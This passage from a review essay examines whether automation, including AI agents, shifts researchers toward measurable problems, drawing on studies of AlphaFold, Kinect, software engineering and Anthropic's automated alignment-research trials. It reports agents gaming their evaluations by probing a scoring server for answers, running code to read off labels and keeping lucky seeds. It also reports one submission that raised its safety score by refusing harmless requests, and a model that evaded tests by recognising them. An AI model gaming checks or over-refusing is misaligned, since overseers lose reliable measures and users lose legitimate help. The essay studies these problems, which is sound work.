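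Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early drug development on the previously unsolved proteins, as measured by tests of whether small molecules attach to them. The estimate is noisy, and companies leave much of this work unpublished. A plausible reason for the delay is that researchers need evidence that a protein matters in a disease before they invest in these tests. Getting that evidence still takes slow experiments on cells and animals, even though AlphaFold removed the shortage of structures.

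### Kinect and the range of one person's work

An older piece of automation also broadened what researchers did. In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for its games console. Within a week, a Spanish student had written software that let other devices read its output. Computer scientists who studied movement had been writing complex programs to infer depth from flat images, or buying special cameras for $10,000 to $20,000. Kinect did much of this work for $150. Microsoft had designed it for games, so its launch had little to do with researchers' existing plans.

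Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, compared publications in computer science and electrical engineering in the four years before and after the launch. They followed 12,549 insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 newcomers, who first did so afterwards. They matched both groups with similar researchers who published on motion sensing in neither period. An algorithm sorted the abstracts into about 50 topics a year. Each figure below is the change relative to the matched researchers.

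| | Insiders | Newcomers | Newcomers, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics, counting repeats | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics | +5% | +43% | +21% |

The total number of topics, counting repeats, rose at almost exactly the same rate as the number of papers, while the number of different topics rose more slowly. Researchers covered more topics mainly because they published more. But the insiders did not narrow their work when Kinect took over some of their tasks, and those who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened their work the most. One insider moved into techniques for diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours.

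The newcomers' figures probably overstate the effect of Kinect. Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by their later publications on motion sensing, so everyone in the group had necessarily taken up something new. The insiders' figures don't have this problem, because those researchers qualified as insiders before the launch. Kinect was also much cheaper than earlier cameras and was heavily publicized, and Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of price and publicity from those of automation.

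Their result is compatible with the narrowing among AI papers, because they measured the range of each person's work, while Hao and colleagues measured the range of a whole collection. If ten researchers each work on a different topic and all of them add motion sensing, each goes from one topic to two, but half of the field's work is now on a single topic. Something like this may have happened after Kinect. The share of new authors in the database who entered with a paper on motion sensing rose from about 1 per cent in 2010 to 2.5 per cent in 2014.

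### Old problems in software engineering

Software engineering is closer to AI safety research than biology is, since its researchers also run experiments on code and language models. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) examined all 4,790 research papers from the main tracks of three leading conferences between 2018 and 2026, except for one conference's 2026 papers, which were not yet available. AI was a central method or subject in 1,939 of them, and by 2025 in more than half of that year's papers. The AI papers accounted for 93.1 per cent of the growth in the conferences' average yearly output. Other research declined in 12 of 21 problem areas.

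Of the 1,318 AI papers from 2023 onwards, 92.6 per cent addressed a problem already present in the papers from 2018 to 2022. Another 90 papers posed a new problem, and nearly all of these problems came from building, using or governing language models. Saghi and colleagues also sorted the AI papers by their attitude to the technology. Only 4.3 per cent questioned its assumptions or developed alternatives, while the rest applied AI to a task or evaluated and supported its use.

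The 92.6 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model labelled each problem old or new from titles and abstracts, and no human checked these particular labels. The scheme had only 22 categories, so a new question could easily fall under an old heading. Saghi and colleagues also did not classify papers without AI in the same way for comparison. Perhaps nine in ten papers in any established field address a problem that someone worked on five years earlier.

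The declines outside AI are more informative, but they don't show why researchers moved. Most of these papers apply language models to tasks such as writing or testing code. Researchers may have chosen this subject because it was exciting or because funders or reviewers favoured it, even if AI saved them no time. In a separate survey of 244 software engineering researchers, AI-driven change was the second most common worry about the field's future, at 20.2 per cent. Only 7 per cent mentioned AI when asked for one change the community should make.

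### What decides between narrowing and broadening

These cases may differ because some tools need data and others supply it. The machine learning in most of the papers Hao and colleagues studied works well only where plenty of examples already exist, so it rewards scientists who work on data-rich topics. AlphaFold and Kinect gave researchers information that they had lacked or could get only at great expense. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect. But in a laboratory game that Hoelzemann and colleagues ran, showing players one fairly good option made them explore less.

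The same AI tool can come from work on a problem with plentiful data and still broaden what scientists study. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that experimenters had been collecting since the 1970s, so its developers had chosen a problem with excellent data. Biologists later used its predictions to study proteins that had received little attention. A count of AI papers might miss this broadening, since by 2024 only about 2 per cent of the protein papers in Hill and Stein's records cited AlphaFold's main papers.

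This explanation fits the evidence but rests on very few cases. Nobody has yet applied the same measure of breadth to both tools that need data and tools that supply it. The drug results also suggest that new data is not enough if researchers still lack something else.

### How far this applies to alignment

AI agents can add to alignment questions that are already well studied or make neglected ones easier to study. A researcher who has an agent run an existing test of flattery on eight more models gets a quick result on a question that already has a test and plenty of data. But researchers have few clear examples of models that hide what they know. An agent might train dozens of small models to conceal a particular fact, and the researcher could then try out detection methods on cases where she knows the answer. People who had avoided the problem because they had nothing to experiment on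 might take it up, much as biologists took up proteins without a known structure.

The comparison has a weak point. Biologists had good reason to trust AlphaFold because it had competed in a contest that compared its predictions with experimental structures that were not yet public. It scored nearly 90 out of 100 on average, about the level that the assessors considered as good as an experiment. No one can hold such a contest for models that conceal knowledge on their own initiative, because nobody has the answers. If planted secrets differ from those that would arise naturally, researchers will have a lot of data on the wrong thing, and deciding whether they differ is partly conceptual research. The hardest alignment problems may therefore resemble drug development, where AI gave researchers a valuable new input but they still had to wait for something it had not made easier.

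Experimental structure determination is a more hopeful comparison. AlphaFold automated one step of the experimenters' work, and they carried on with the rest. Similarly, a safety researcher who values conceptual work might let an agent run her experiments and keep working on the same problems. But AlphaFold's developers built it for one task, whereas agents can do many steps of an experiment. Agents may therefore change how much effort experiments take, relative to conceptual work, much more than AlphaFold changed the effort of solving a structure.

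Hill and Stein had three years of papers to examine after a single release, and they had to stop at 2024 because database curators take a long time to add new papers. Safety researchers, by contrast, have had several generations of agents in less time, so a project that began with one agent may have finished with a much better one. A count of papers would mix the effects of different agents. Many safety researchers also publish on blogs and preprint servers, and Ding and colleagues left out preprints because their citation records are often incomplete. The safety field therefore needs its own publication record.

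Software engineering is the closest cautionary case for AI safety, because its researchers adopted language models quickly and mostly applied them to familiar problems. The new problems they took up arose almost entirely from language models, which most safety researchers study. The same count would therefore probably show a larger share of new problems in safety research, whether or not agents influenced researchers' choices. A high share would be little evidence of whether agents had drawn people away from the older, harder problems.

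## Trials in which AI agents do alignment research

Publication records seldom explain why researchers chose a problem. The reasons are easier to find in trials where AI agents are given a whole alignment problem, because the people running the trial have to pick the problem first and usually explain their choice. In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two such trials on problems that a computer could score. In July, a Princeton-led group reported a trial on open-ended questions, with very different results.

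### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong supervision is an experimental stand-in for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. A small, weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, getting many of them wrong. Researchers then train a stronger model on those labels. If the strong model only copies the weak model, it learns the mistakes too, so researchers look for a training method that makes it better than the weak model.

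Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to agents. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak teacher's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

Suppose the weak teacher can tell which of two chat replies people prefer 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65 per cent scores 0.25, and one that gets it to 80 per cent scores 1.

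Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of this kind, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours) and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings and code. A remote server held the correct answers and returned a score whenever an agent submitted predictions.

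The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the trial, reports that agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, but still well short of 0.97.

The comparison favours the agents in one respect. They could submit predictions on the test data as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on it. Wen and colleagues also caught them cheating in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

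- On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.
- On a task that involved predicting whether code was correct, agents ran the code and read off the result.
- Agents trained with many random starting settings, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

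Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found, and the researchers used only the chat data for the main search because that data was harder to exploit.

The researchers then tested whether the agents' ideas worked elsewhere. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they applied it too crudely, since they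 tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgements. Even so, the trial gives much better evidence that agents can raise a score than that their methods are useful for production models.

### Ten failures that already had tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The agents trained small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers gave the agents three to five benchmarks (standard tests) to improve on and kept another hidden.

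The search began with four agents writing a shared survey of existing methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped improving:

1. Each agent read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it had any results. Other AI systems checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
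3. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the score and code for the others to build on.

Researchers call this hill-climbing, because each round starts from whatever has raised the score so far. A method's score on each benchmark was how far it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, as a percentage. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 per cent. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall, even if it closed the whole gap on the other.

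For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the misbehaviour in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the model.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the version on Anthropic's blog) reports that the best methods also lowered the models' scores for following instructions on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed general abilities, but with only 200 test questions they could not distinguish drops of this size from noise.

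Unlike the April trial, this one had some success on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on the audits, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The audits covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, whereas a developer's alignment training has to deal with many others.

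### Agents against experienced researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team implemented and scored. The ideas covered seven failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

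The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Some of these ideas might have needed only a small correction, which an agent could have made in its next round. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would have let the researchers revise their proposals, or compared their ideas with the agents' first attempts.

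The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost roughly $960, excluding GPUs. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

The agents also did not seem to need the researchers' guidance. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets performed about equally well. All the agents had read a survey of mostly human research, so the result suggests that one more proposal from a researcher added little to that survey, not that human ideas are useless.

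On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also tried giving each of the five agents a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods and their final results were no better. In the April trial, by contrast, separate starting points helped a great deal. One possible reason is that the April directions were vague, while the August ideas were complete proposals. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues had found that agents did worse with specific ideas chosen in advance than with loose directions.

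Across the ten failures, the diversity of the agents' ideas stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while their scores rose. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, communities that converged in this way often settled too early on a decent solution. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely the agents explored and how well they did. But when the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, the winning method for power seeking did much better in the audits, so the ordinary search had missed a better method there. The winning method for sycophancy did worse.

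### Why they chose these problems

Wen and colleagues call weak-to-strong supervision "outcome-gradable", meaning that a computer can score a solution. Anthropic states that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not as neat. Chen and colleagues give three reasons for their choice of problem: existing benchmarks can measure the failures, unlike those in scalable oversight or in eliciting a model's latent knowledge; progress depends on a slow cycle of human work that agents can speed up; and the work is relatively safe to automate, because a benchmark tests whether a fix works.

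*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that people are systematically bad at judging much alignment research, and that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. If so, people have a safety reason as well as a practical one to give agents the measurable problems first.

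The researchers applied the same standard when choosing models. They used a model for a given failure only if its score on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9, and they preferred models with the most room to improve. This is sensible experimental design, but it means the ten failures are ones on which agents had a good chance of making visible progress.

Making a hard problem gradable can remove what makes it hard. The main deception benchmarks in the trial count a model as lying when it contradicts, under pressure, a belief that it states in neutral conditions. A model that concealed the same fact in both conditions would pass, and detecting such concealment is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The weak-to-strong trial could be scored only because the researchers had the correct labels and withheld them. Nobody will have such labels for questions that only a superhuman system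 can answer.

These choices are limited evidence about the field as a whole, because anyone who wants to show that agents can do research will naturally start with a problem where success is easy to demonstrate. Wen and colleagues expect that agents will eventually move people toward vaguer and riskier ideas instead, since researchers can spend the time saved on well-specified problems on those ideas. This would hold if the two kinds of work are complements, as in the forty-hour example with an elasticity of 0.5. Neither trial recorded what the researchers did with the time they saved.

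### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agents' work.

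One question, from safety research, was whether people can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. These traits matter for safety because they affect, for example, whether a model cheats during training. The other question was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to graphics processors.

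The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who predicted what would happen had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to the ones they had first had themselves. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6.

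The agents went wrong mainly in deciding what to do next. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. After a few failed attempts at a detector, the other agent concluded that no detector of that kind could work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, not by starting again with a new approach. Each finished with more than half of its model credits unspent.

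Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between the two results cannot be due to a weaker model. In their trial, every half-hour experiment returned a number, so an agent could see that an idea had failed and copy a more successful one from the leaderboard. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle the question and when a result was good enough.

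However, the standards also differed, so it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to the missing score. An agent in the August trial needed one good score out of about 150 attempts and did not have to convince an expert that its method was original. The shadow evaluations judged a single paper on each question.

Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design. To check whether their choice of software had caused the failures, they repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol used better data but ran out of credits in a little over two days and failed in much the same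 ways. They plan to test stronger models.

David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, forecast that agents would be ready for open-ended experimental work in mid-2027, and a failure in mid-2026 is consistent with that. Experiments could also help to answer both questions. None of the three trials asked agents to do conceptual research.

### When designing the test limits progress

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws in the tests. Anthropic says only that this could happen. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

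The August trial is good evidence that the quality of the test matters. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2 per cent on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. In a separate run on a larger model, the submission with the highest safety score (48, against 21.6 for the best accepted submission) achieved it partly by refusing harmless requests more often. The researchers rejected it only because they had added a check for this in advance.

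They also audited four methods from different places on the leaderboard for each of two failures. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the safety improvement in the audits came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Agents that climbed from the middle to the top raised their benchmark scores but made the models little or no safer. With only eight methods, Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the gains level off or the test was too imprecise to detect further gains. If they do level off, a better benchmark would help more than another day of searching.

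People also seem hard to replace in this part of the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people direct agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at locating cheating in a piece of research.

If evaluation design becomes the bottleneck, researchers will have a strong reason to spend more time building tests. This could move them towards the hardest problems or away from them. Some of the work is routine. For each benchmark, for example, Chen and colleagues manually inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses. Deciding what a test should count as deception is much harder, and is formalisation in Africa's sense. A researcher who builds a fourth benchmark for flattery can set agents to work on it the next day, but one who tries to build the first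 convincing test for concealed knowledge may have nothing to give them for years. The test for concealed knowledge would probably be far more valuable, though.

How long a test takes also depends on the kind of failure. The August trial relied on half-hour experiments, but Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. Agents could then try far fewer methods, and alignment might improve more slowly than AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. To shorten the wait, Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

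They also want to automate part of test building. One system would take a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure and produce a realistic evaluation that reliably provokes it. Another would predict failures that have not yet appeared, using earlier generations of models as training examples. These tools would reduce the work of turning a known failure into a test, but people would still have to recognise the behaviour in the transcripts as a failure.

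## What safety researchers have worked on since AI agents arrived

In the trials, people picked problems that suited the agents. Safety researchers in general may have done the same since coding agents spread in 2025, but no published study appears to have isolated the agents' effect on which problems researchers choose. The evidence is indirect and consists of yearly lists of safety research, a survey from before the agents, and the reasons researchers gave for changing direction.

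### Counts of papers by agenda

The fullest record is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. The compilers sorted papers and blog posts into about 70 agendas, meaning groups of projects that share aims, methods or leaders. They covered the year to 30 November 2025, which was roughly the first year of widespread coding agents. Adding up the entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives 772 outputs, though some may appear under more than one agenda:

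| Type of research | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour, mostly without looking inside them | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability and other work with models' internal activity | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs, and whose values AI should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

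Most of this work is empirical. The largest agenda was red-teaming, in which researchers attack models or provoke them into misbehaving, with 57 outputs. Emergent misalignment, the effect in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiments, had 17 outputs. Extracting latent knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues had described four years earlier, had nine.

These totals aren't evidence of a change from the year before. The list grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800, which the compilers attribute in their *Methodology* to a more thorough search and growth in the field. They estimate that the field grew by about 20 per cent a year, which would have taken 300 links to only about 360. Most of the increase probably came from the search, which now included a systematic scan of a preprint server for alignment papers. The extra academic papers could change the mix of topics even if no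 researcher had changed subject.

The compilers also changed their categories. In 2024 they divided the field mainly into understanding models and controlling them. In 2025 they divided it mainly by whether a method looks inside the model, and they moved evaluations out of the understanding category into a separate section.

Staff estimates are also hard to compare. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that more than 1,000 people worked full time on adjusting models' behaviour with feedback. A year later its compilers put the figure at more than 500, but half of these people probably hadn't left. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) is a separate count of organisations and staff, and one commenter thought it probably missed dozens of organisations.

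Conceptual research is especially easy to miss. The 2025 compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone could already write a paper on. A researcher who spent the year trying and failing to define "deceptive" would not appear. The entries also contain mistakes. Someone from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found that the titles of the three entries on its work were invented.

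Even a perfect list would count papers instead of hours. In the forty-hour example with an elasticity of 0.5, sweeps rise from half of the researcher's output to about 69 per cent, even though she spends fewer hours on them. Experimental papers could therefore make up a growing share of the list while researchers were putting more effort into conceptual work.

### The tilt towards experiments before 2025

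Safety research already leaned towards experiments before coding agents spread. One compiler of the first review in the series, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), had wanted to cover only technical alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, such as evaluations and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability. He also said that the active agendas had changed completely in his five years in the field. Topics in AI safety change quickly anyway, so a large change after 2025 might have nothing to do with agents.

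In 2024 the compilers wrote that the shift from alignment towards control they had noticed the year before seemed to have continued. Control ranked second in the forecaster's ratings of how well AI suits each safety area. Starting a count in 2025 might make agents appear responsible for growth that began in 2023.

A survey from spring 2024 gave similar results. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked about 125 alignment researchers which directions they found promising. Evaluations and interpretability came first, followed by methods for adjusting current models, plans to have AI solve alignment, and theory.

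Berg and colleagues suspected that people preferred evaluations and interpretability because they could make more tangible, measurable and prestigious progress there in the short term. This explanation favors their employer, AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches and expected its own to be among the unpopular ones. They also recruited nearly all respondents through one online forum. Still, respondents preferred experimental areas before they had today's agents, even though most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) within five years.

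### Why DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction

The best-documented change of direction concerns a Google DeepMind team that Neel Nanda leads. The team used to pursue the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, which means working out exactly how a model computes its answers. In late 2025 it announced that over the past year it had moved to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The method, as the team described it in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, works roughly like this:

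1. Choose a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they notice a test.
2. Find a task on today's models that gives a measurable result and tracks that goal. The team calls this a proxy task.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, and develop new ones only if those fail.

Researchers can also start from curiosity, but they should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms their findings. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

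The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0 per cent for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. Researchers there compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity as it ran, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This crude method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

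DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activity, and it improved that accuracy without learning what the improvement was good for. Switching to proxy tasks gave the team clearer answers. For instance, it had predicted that a detector built from a sparse autoencoder would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to find. The team then lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research.

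It gave several reasons for the wider change:

- Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as scheming and awareness of tests.
- Researchers had better ways to train a chosen fault into a model, such as a hidden goal, so that they could test methods on a case where they knew the answer.
- Progress on complete reverse-engineering had disappointed the team, and the errors in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away.
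- The team thought AGI might arrive within two to five years and particularly valued work that would pay off in that time.

The team did not include AI research tools among these reasons. It mentioned them only in a list of the field's successes, noting that researchers had systematised some investigations to the point of having agents do them. In a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also credited more capable models with widening the range of questions people could study, but he did not name agents as a cause.

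The timing supports the team's account. Nanda says the decisive lesson came in 2024, when the team stopped asking how completely it had decomposed a model and began asking what the technique could do. Agents had not yet spread. But the rest of the change took place during 2025, and the new method suits agents very well because it favours quick experiments with measurable results. Agents may have made the method more attractive without anyone noticing, much as Gans did not notice his own weaker choices until referees objected.

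The change was barely visible in the yearly list, which included three outputs on pragmatic interpretability in the year to November 2025, compared with 33 on reverse-engineering and 44 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods. The team published its statement just as that period ended, so work by any researchers who followed it would appear only in later lists.

### Accounts from researchers who use agents

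Few safety researchers have publicly described how agents led them to start or drop a project. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanked Nanda for explaining himself and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The researchers who publish explanations are probably unusual, and a team that switched projects because agents had made another one easy would have little reason to announce it.

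BlueDot Impact trains people who want to enter AI safety. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends using agents for all the coding in a 30-hour project and spending the hours saved on further questions, extra experiments and writing. It says newcomers should be learning research taste, which it describes as choosing experiments, forming hypotheses and updating on surprising results. A newcomer who follows this advice will probably run more experiments than one who doesn't. But the advice is for people who have already chosen an experimental project, and the piece reports no data on what they would have done without agents.

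Agents have clearly created one topic, the automation of safety research itself. Arb Research lists a DeepMind team working on automating alignment research, and Anthropic's trials belong to the same topic. Even this idea is older than the tools, since respondents to the 2024 survey were already rating plans to have AI solve alignment.

### Other causes of a shift towards experiments

These signs show that the field favoured experiments before it had agents, and that one prominent team gave reasons other than agents for changing direction. They don't rule out an effect from agents. The yearly list ends in November 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Even if a later list showed a clear rise in experimental work, at least four causes other than agents could explain it.

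Safety researchers now have better models to study. According to DeepMind's team, researchers had theorised for years about models that recognise when they are being tested, but had barely seen one before 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda said that real examples of hypothesised safety problems were starting to appear. Researchers can't run experiments on such behaviour until a model shows it, no matter how quickly they can write code.

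Companies can offer the researchers they hire the newest models, their training data and a lot of computing power, all of which favour experiments. DeepMind's team acknowledged these advantages but denied that it had changed direction to prove itself useful to Google. It pointed out that people outside the companies had argued for the same approach. The denial seems sincere, but staff may not notice gradual pressure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in September 2024. Repeating the review with the same categories could show whether the mix of research inside those companies has changed since.

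In 2024 Arb's compilers wrote that basically everyone funded evaluations, and they guessed that the total for 2023–4 was in the tens of millions of dollars. Simplex, a small group that applies mathematical theory to interpretability, had $74,000 in announced funding. The compilers stopped collating these figures in 2025, so it is unclear from the reviews whether funding shifted before researchers did. Regulation may also have increased demand for evaluations, since companies and regulators use them to decide which precautions a model needs.

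People who expect AGI soon have less time for slow theoretical work. Arb recorded company leaders' forecasts for fully automating AI research, which included mid-2027 and March 2028. DeepMind's team wrote that it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so a shorter forecast may have added urgency without determining the team's method.

Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern:

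| Cause | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|
| AI agents | Experiments increase on old models as well as new ones, and most among researchers with the best agents |
| Better models to study | Experiments increase mainly on new models and newly observed behaviour, even among people who write their own code |
| Company hiring | People change topics when they join a company, and those who stay where they are mostly keep theirs |
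| Funders' preferences | Topics change some months after funding calls, and less among people with secure funding |
| Short forecasts | People who expect AGI soonest change most, whatever tools they use, and drop slow experiments as well as slow theory |

When a company releases a new model, researchers usually get a more interesting subject to study and a more capable assistant on the same day. Timing alone will therefore rarely show whether they changed what they work on because agents could help them or because they had better models to study.

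Differences in access to agents are more useful for estimating their effect. Suppose two institutes study the newest models, but only one lets its staff use coding agents. Over a year, experiments rise from 50 to 65 per cent of working hours at the institute with agents and from 50 to 60 per cent at the other. Better models, funders or forecasts could explain the ten points that both gained, so the estimated effect of the agents is the remaining five. This estimate would be too high if the first institute had allowed agents because its staff were already planning more experiments. It would be too low if researchers at the second institute copied topics that agents had made popular elsewhere. Arb's lists include neither working hours nor who used an agent, so they can't be used to make this comparison.

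## The arguments over whether the shift helps or harms the hardest problems

People disagree about whether it would be good if AI agents moved safety researchers towards experiments, and even a perfect record of researchers' hours wouldn't settle this. Some think safety research was already avoiding its hardest problems and that agents will make this worse. Others think experiments are the best route to those problems, or are most of what the field needs anyway. Several of these arguments began before coding agents spread, as disputes about what researchers should study.

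### The streetlight argument

In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most researchers in the field choose easy problems over those that plausibly stand between humanity and survival.

The first argument is about selection. Suppose Alice and Bob both enter the field on short grants. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for work on governance. Bob spends the same months on AI debate and produces some small but tangible results. He carries on and funders keep paying him because his results are easy to see, even though it is hard to measure whether they will ever matter.

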